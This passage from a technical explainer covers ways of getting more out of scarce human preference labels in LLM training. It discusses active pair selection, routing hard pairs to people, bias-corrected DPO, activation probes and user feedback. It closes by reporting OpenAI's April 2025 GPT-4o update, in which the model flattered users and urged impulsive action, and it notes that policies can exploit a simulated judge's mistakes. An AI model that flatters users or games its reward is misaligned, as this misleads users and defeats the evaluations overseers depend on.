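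Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that their model could already judge responses to some extent, but needed human rankings to do so reliably. Before training on examples of judging, it agreed with human rankings only 65.1 per cent of the time, and a different scoring prompt cut that to 26.6 per cent. Gorbett and Shirazi's experiments also suggest that an outside model helps. Qwen2.5-0.5B's win rate against the conventionally trained version was 25.2 per cent when it acted as its own verifier, and 34.0 per cent when the verifier was a larger model from another family.

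A developer can check which situation applies before training by having people label 500 pairs of the model's own responses, which costs $500 to $5,000, and comparing their choices with the model's. This measures agreement to within about 4 percentage points. Small models may do no better than chance on this test, in which case a self-rewarding loop would have no useful signal to train on. A model that passes still needs to be tested again during training, since both RLME and the search system worked well before they failed.

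## Getting more from fewer human labels and from user feedback

Even a self-judging model needs a few hundred human labels to check its judgement. A developer who can afford several thousand has to choose which pairs people will label. In standard RLHF, labellers judge whatever pairs the model produces, including pairs with an obvious winner and pairs that are almost identical. Newer methods choose more informative pairs, send people only the pairs that an AI judge probably got wrong, or use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. Chatbot users also rate answers for free, but what they like in the moment can differ from what helps them.

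### Asking about the most disputed pair

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They started from a fine-tuned version of Gemma, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and used prompts on writing, coding, science and other subjects. Their algorithm works through the prompts in batches of 64:

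1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, estimates how likely a labeller is to choose each response in every pair. The networks start from different random weights, so they give different estimates where the data doesn't settle the matter.
3. The algorithm picks the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most and sends it to the labeller.
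4. The labeller's choices update the reward model and the ensemble.
5. The new reward model immediately trains the policy, and the next batch begins.

Suppose four of the networks each give one short letter to the brother a 50 per cent chance of beating another short letter. The variance is zero, and a label would improve the networks little because they all predict a toss-up. Now suppose they give a letter chances of 10, 20, 80 and 90 per cent of beating a page of advice. The average is still 50 per cent, but the variance is 0.125, and a label will show which networks are wrong.

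In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

In step 5, the policy raises or lowers the probability of each response according to this signal:

$$s = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Here *p* is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response beats its partner, and ε (epsilon) is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If *p* is 0.7 and ε is 0.05, the better response gets a signal of 0.25 and the worse one gets −0.15. Without the nudge, the signals would be 0.2 and −0.2, which sum to zero. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and the nudge prevented this without a lower learning rate.

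Asghari and colleagues found that the reward model was necessary. When they updated the policy directly from the labels instead, their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of online training with a reward model. This fits the evidence that a reward model gets more out of a limited set of comparisons than DPO does.

### What the tenfold saving is worth

At $1 per label, 20,000 labels cost $20,000 and 200,000 cost $200,000, so the method would save $180,000. At $10 per label, it would save $1.8 million. The ensemble adds less than 5 per cent to the reward model's parameters. Although the method samples 16 responses at a time, it generates fewer in total than the offline baseline (roughly 640,000 compared with about 800,000), because the baseline has ten times as many prompts.

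However, these experiments replaced human labellers with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices. The same simulator also judged the win rates, so the policy could raise its win rate by learning to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be hard to predict, as people's are. But it applies one fixed scale of rewards with random noise, whereas real labellers have different tastes and sometimes no settled preference.

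The offline baseline is also weaker than current practice. It collects every label on responses from the starting model, while developers such as Meta already refresh their data in rounds. Asghari and colleagues tested a version of that practice, with retraining after every 25,600 labels, and it also beat the offline baseline. A developer who already works in rounds would therefore probably save less than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues also cite earlier work on choosing informative pairs, which reported two- to fivefold savings.

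Their most striking claim is that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the largest offline run used. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100 per cent, although policies trained against an imperfect reward model usually peak and then get worse. No developer would pay $1 billion for labels, so nobody would actually save the projected amount.

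Collecting the labels from people would also be slow. A run of 20,000 labels has about 313 batches, and training has to wait for each one. If 64 labellers worked at the same time and took five minutes per label, the waits would total 26 hours. With the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes, they would total six years. A developer would need labellers on call, who would probably charge more per label.

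### Simpler ways to choose pairs, and how they fail

A simpler rule is to ask people to compare the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50-50. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested such a rule in a simulation of 100 items with hidden quality scores. The rule works like a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar results. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to recover the hidden scores more accurately than this method did.

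The simulation compared the same 100 items repeatedly, whereas a language model keeps writing new responses. The rule also treats the two pairs in the letter example the same, since both have an average prediction of 50 per cent. A developer using it would be as likely to pay for a label on the toss-up between two similar letters as on the pair that the ensemble disagrees about.

A poorly designed rule can waste labels for a long time. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, examined methods that encourage the policy to produce responses of uncertain quality. Suppose a model can write one good letter and two poor ones, and there aren't yet enough labels to tell how the poor ones compare with the good one. The method makes both poor letters more likely because their quality is uncertain. Labellers then mostly compare the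 poor letters with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one.

Li and Yan proved that one existing method can stay stuck like this for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the maximum reward divided by β. With a maximum reward of 1 and a β of 0.1, the policy has at least a one-in-six chance of staying far from the best one for about 11,000 comparisons, which would cost $11,000 to $110,000. Their remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The proofs cover a simplified case with a short list of possible responses and no prompts, so they show how the failure happens but not how common it is.

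### Sending the hard pairs to people

An AI judge can label the easy pairs for less than a cent each, which leaves the human budget for the hard ones. The difficulty is telling which pairs are hard without already knowing the right answers. *RLTHF*, by researchers at Microsoft, uses a reward model to find them.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs. For most pairs, the response GPT-4o chose gets a clearly higher score. But suppose GPT-4o usually prefers letters that avoid blame and in one case chose a letter that blames the brother. The reward model has learned the general pattern, so it scores the chosen letter lower than the rejected one, which suggests that GPT-4o's label is wrong.

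If the scores contradict the label very strongly, the method reverses the label automatically. People judge the pairs that fall just short of that threshold. The developer then trains a new reward model on the human labels, counting each one four times, and on the AI labels that the scores support. The developer leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels. Each round adds human labels for 1 per cent of the full dataset. After six or seven rounds, the final reward model relabels all the pairs for DPO.

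The table gives win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on the hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels made up 6 per cent of the total in dialogue and 7 per cent in summaries. For the 161,000 pairs in the dialogue dataset, the developer would buy about 9,700 human labels for $9,700 to $97,000, whereas labelling every pair would cost $161,000 to $1.6 million. The choice of pairs matters, since the same number of human labels on random pairs gave much less improvement. New human labels were also essential in a test that started from the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Five rounds with them raised the reward model's accuracy in dialogue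 from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent, while five rounds without them raised it only to 75.7.

These results rely on unusually clean "human" labels. Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human choices and reversed those that didn't match its predictions (25 per cent in dialogue and 20 per cent in summaries). They then used the resulting labels both as the labellers' answers and as the standard for measuring accuracy. A developer who buys only 6 per cent of the labels couldn't clean them this way, because the method used all of them. The cleaning also made the labels easier for another reward model to learn.

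Real labellers would make more mistakes, probably most often on the hard pairs that the method sends them. By the earlier calculation, a label that is right 65 per cent of the time carries little more than a third of the information of one that is right 75 per cent of the time. Part of the saving could therefore disappear, and the developer might need several labellers per pair, or experts, for the pairs that people still have to judge.

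*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with real people on a much larger scale. The developers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and annotators checked a small part of them under strict rules. The annotators could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Over eight rounds, the developers tested their reward model against these human-checked labels. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. If it was right with 90 per cent confidence, they retrieved only one.

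Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using prompts that included similar human-checked examples. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the next stage, the trained reward models filtered and relabelled the remaining pairs without further human work, leaving 26 million pairs in total.

A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 per cent across seven benchmarks after training on this data. The best earlier open reward model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues report that human annotation contributed to the result. But their main measure is accuracy on reward-model benchmarks, which poorly predicts how well a reward model will train a policy.

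Developers can use the same idea with a more expensive AI judge in place of people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes using a fast reward model to score most responses during reinforcement learning and sending the uncertain ones to a reasoning model. This lowers computing costs compared with using the reasoning model for every response, but it doesn't remove any bias the reasoning model has.

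### Subtracting the judge's average error

Routing tries to find individual wrong labels. A developer can also estimate how far the AI judge is off on average and correct the training loss by that amount, without knowing which labels are wrong. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this to DPO. They need a large set of *N* pairs with AI labels and a small set of *n* pairs with both AI and human labels. The corrected loss is:

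$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(\hat z_j\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big[\ell\big(\hat z_i\big) - \ell\big(z_i\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, *ẑ* is the AI label and *z* is the human label. The first sum is the loss on AI labels. The formula subtracts the second sum, which measures how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones. The weight *w_i* is 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets. Otherwise it adjusts for how likely each response was under the two models.

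Suppose every pair contains a short letter and a page of advice. Across 100,000 pairs, an AI judge picks the letter 45 per cent of the time. On 1,000 other pairs, the judge picks it 46 per cent of the time and people pick it 60 per cent of the time. The judge's share is 14 points too low, so the corrected share is 45 + 14 = 59 per cent. Trained on the AI labels alone, DPO would learn a reward for the letter that is 0.20 lower than for the advice, but the correction makes it 0.36 higher.

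The 1,000 human labels already gave an estimate of 60 per cent on their own, so the 100,000 AI labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. That depends on how often the judge and the labellers disagree about individual pairs:

| Pairs on which judge and people disagree | Typical error after correction | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 points | 1,800 |
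| 25% | 1.5 points | 1,030 |
| 31% | 1.7 points | 820 |

With 15 per cent disagreement, the AI labels are as useful as about 800 extra human ones. With 25 per cent they add almost nothing, and with 31 per cent the developer would do better to ignore them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2 L disagreed with people on 22 per cent of summary pairs and about 31 per cent of helpful-dialogue pairs. The example covers only one kind of pair, but in real training AI labels can also cover subjects that a small human set leaves out.

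Xia and colleagues tested the method on a small Qwen model. In their main experiments, they randomly reversed 40 per cent of the labels in human-labelled datasets to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the correct label on 20 per cent of the pairs. They also ran a more realistic test, in which a small language model acted as the AI judge and a larger one stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62 per cent of pairs.

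| Test | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates against reference responses, with a language model as the judge. The correction closed about 90 per cent of the gap when the errors were random, but only 60 per cent when they came from an actual model. Random errors aren't biased towards long responses or any other kind, so the test with a model's errors is the better guide to how well the method would work with a real judge.

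The experiments also lack an important comparison with ordinary DPO trained only on the 20 per cent of pairs with correct labels. The calculation above suggests that this might do about as well when the judge is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, giving extra weight to the human labels raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7 to 77.6 per cent in an online version of the method that Xia and colleagues based on IPO.

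Every correction of this kind needs some labels that the developer trusts. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between expensive true answers and cheap comparisons of two AI-generated answers. A content moderator, for example, might investigate a post fully or just say which of two AI risk scores looks more plausible. The paper proves that without a meaningful share of true answers, the estimate stays wrong however many comparisons the developer buys. Its method estimates statistics and doesn't train a model. In open-ended work, the closest thing to a true answer is a careful person's opinion, so that person's mistakes carry over into the correction.

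### Reading preferences from a model's activations

Some developers can't buy even a few thousand labels, for instance because they want to reflect the preferences of a small community. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) start from 500 labelled pairs. They run each response through the language model and record the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading the text, from layers near the middle. They then train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the activations of chosen responses from those of rejected ones. They use the probe to label another 50,000 pairs and train the model on those pairs with DPO or a related method.

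This can work even when the model is a poor judge. Galatolo and Beloucif had several models label pairs directly, using a written rubric, and compared their choices with the original labels. Those labels came from people in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of dialogue comparisons, and from language models in Nectar and UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
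|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Nectar | 49.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 63.4% | 71.2% |

The smallest models did no better than chance on any dataset, and no model did meaningfully better than chance on the human labels in HH-RLHF. Automatically improving the prompt made little difference. The probe matched 57 to 62 per cent of the HH-RLHF labels, so the activations contained some information about people's preferences that didn't show up in the models' answers.

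The probe has considerable room to improve. Human annotators agree with one another on about 63 per cent of such pairs, which by the earlier formula corresponds to labels that are about 75 per cent accurate. A perfect predictor would match about 75 per cent of those labels. Galatolo and Beloucif consider the probe close to the limit because they compare its accuracy with the 63 per cent agreement rate.

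When both methods had 500 labels, the probe method beat direct DPO training for four of five models. For Qwen 3 14B, it won 47.0 per cent of comparisons and lost 28.6 per cent, but direct training caught up once it had 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. The probe method therefore saves a developer roughly 500 to 2,000 labels, which is $500 to $2,000 at $1 each or $5,000 to $20,000 at $10 each. It makes sense mainly where suitable labellers are scarce.

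A language model judged most of these results, though a small test with four human annotators showed the same pattern. IPO was less affected by the probe's errors than DPO was, and softening the labels to make DPO less confident also helped.

The method may be most useful for groups whose tastes differ from those in standard training data. Galatolo and Beloucif tested it on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Chosen and rejected responses had clearly different average activations in a Llama model trained only on web text, but much of that difference disappeared in the version trained to chat. This suggests that preference training can make a model worse at recognising what other groups prefer, and so worse at judging responses for them. Galatolo and Beloucif evaluated the policies trained with the method only by how closely their responses resembled the ones people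 had chosen, so it remains unclear whether members of those groups would like the new responses better.

### Free labels from users

Chatbot users judge responses for free. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks a single response as good or bad, which is the kind of data KTO learns from. A developer can also train a reward model to predict these ratings and add its score to the main reward. Regenerations are harder to interpret. If someone asks for another version of a letter to their brother and then copies it, the developer could record the new letter as preferred to the first. But people also regenerate out of curiosity, or to compare a second version with one they already like, so many of these labels would be wrong.

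Users have an advantage over paid labellers because they know their own situation. Someone who wants to write to an estranged brother, for example, knows the brother. *Users as Annotators* (2025) similarly argues that users' prompts increasingly cover topics that hired annotators may not know well. But a company can train and monitor its annotators, and it can't make users read carefully before they click.

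The paper looks at side-by-side comparisons of responses from two different models. If one model is stronger, attentive users should choose it more often, while casual users may pick either one equally often. A developer can use this difference to judge how reliable a user's choices are. Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 75 per cent of the time and casual users 50 per cent. An attentive user is then about 14 times as likely as a casual one to pick it in exactly 15 of 20 comparisons, and a casual user is about 18 times as likely as an attentive one to pick it in exactly 10 of 20. However, a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and the developer would give that person's taste less weight.

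Free votes can also lower quality directly, as they did when Ivison and colleagues trained a model on votes from Chatbot Arena.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which free user ratings made a widely used product worse. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

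OpenAI trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of why an update had made the model sycophantic, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adds that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the update's changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

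A small example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose one reply tells the user that they may owe their brother an apology, and another tells them that the quarrel was entirely the brother's fault. The main reward model scores the honest reply 0.5 points higher. A reward model trained on thumbs scores the flattering reply 0.8 points higher. If the developer gives the thumbs score a weight of *w*, the honest reply's overall advantage is:

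$$0.5 - 0.8w$$

At a weight of 0.5, the honest reply still scores 0.1 higher, but at 0.75 the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and reinforcement learning will make it more common. The main reward model hasn't changed, and the thumbs feedback may still be accurate for most other prompts.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. The company had asked its testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But the update had done well in A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions of a product, so the company launched it.

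The A/B tests and the thumbs ratings both relied on users' early reactions, so good results in both were weaker evidence than they seemed. The testers' doubts were a more independent warning. OpenAI's explanation is an after-the-fact diagnosis, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings alone.

Paying people to compare the old and new versions would have cost relatively little, at most about $10,000 for 1,000 comparisons. The labellers would have needed clear instructions to look for flattery, since paid judges also tend to prefer flattering responses. OpenAI said it would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click. A user who likes a flattering reply about a letter today may discover weeks later that the letter made a quarrel worse,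 and the developer may never hear about it.
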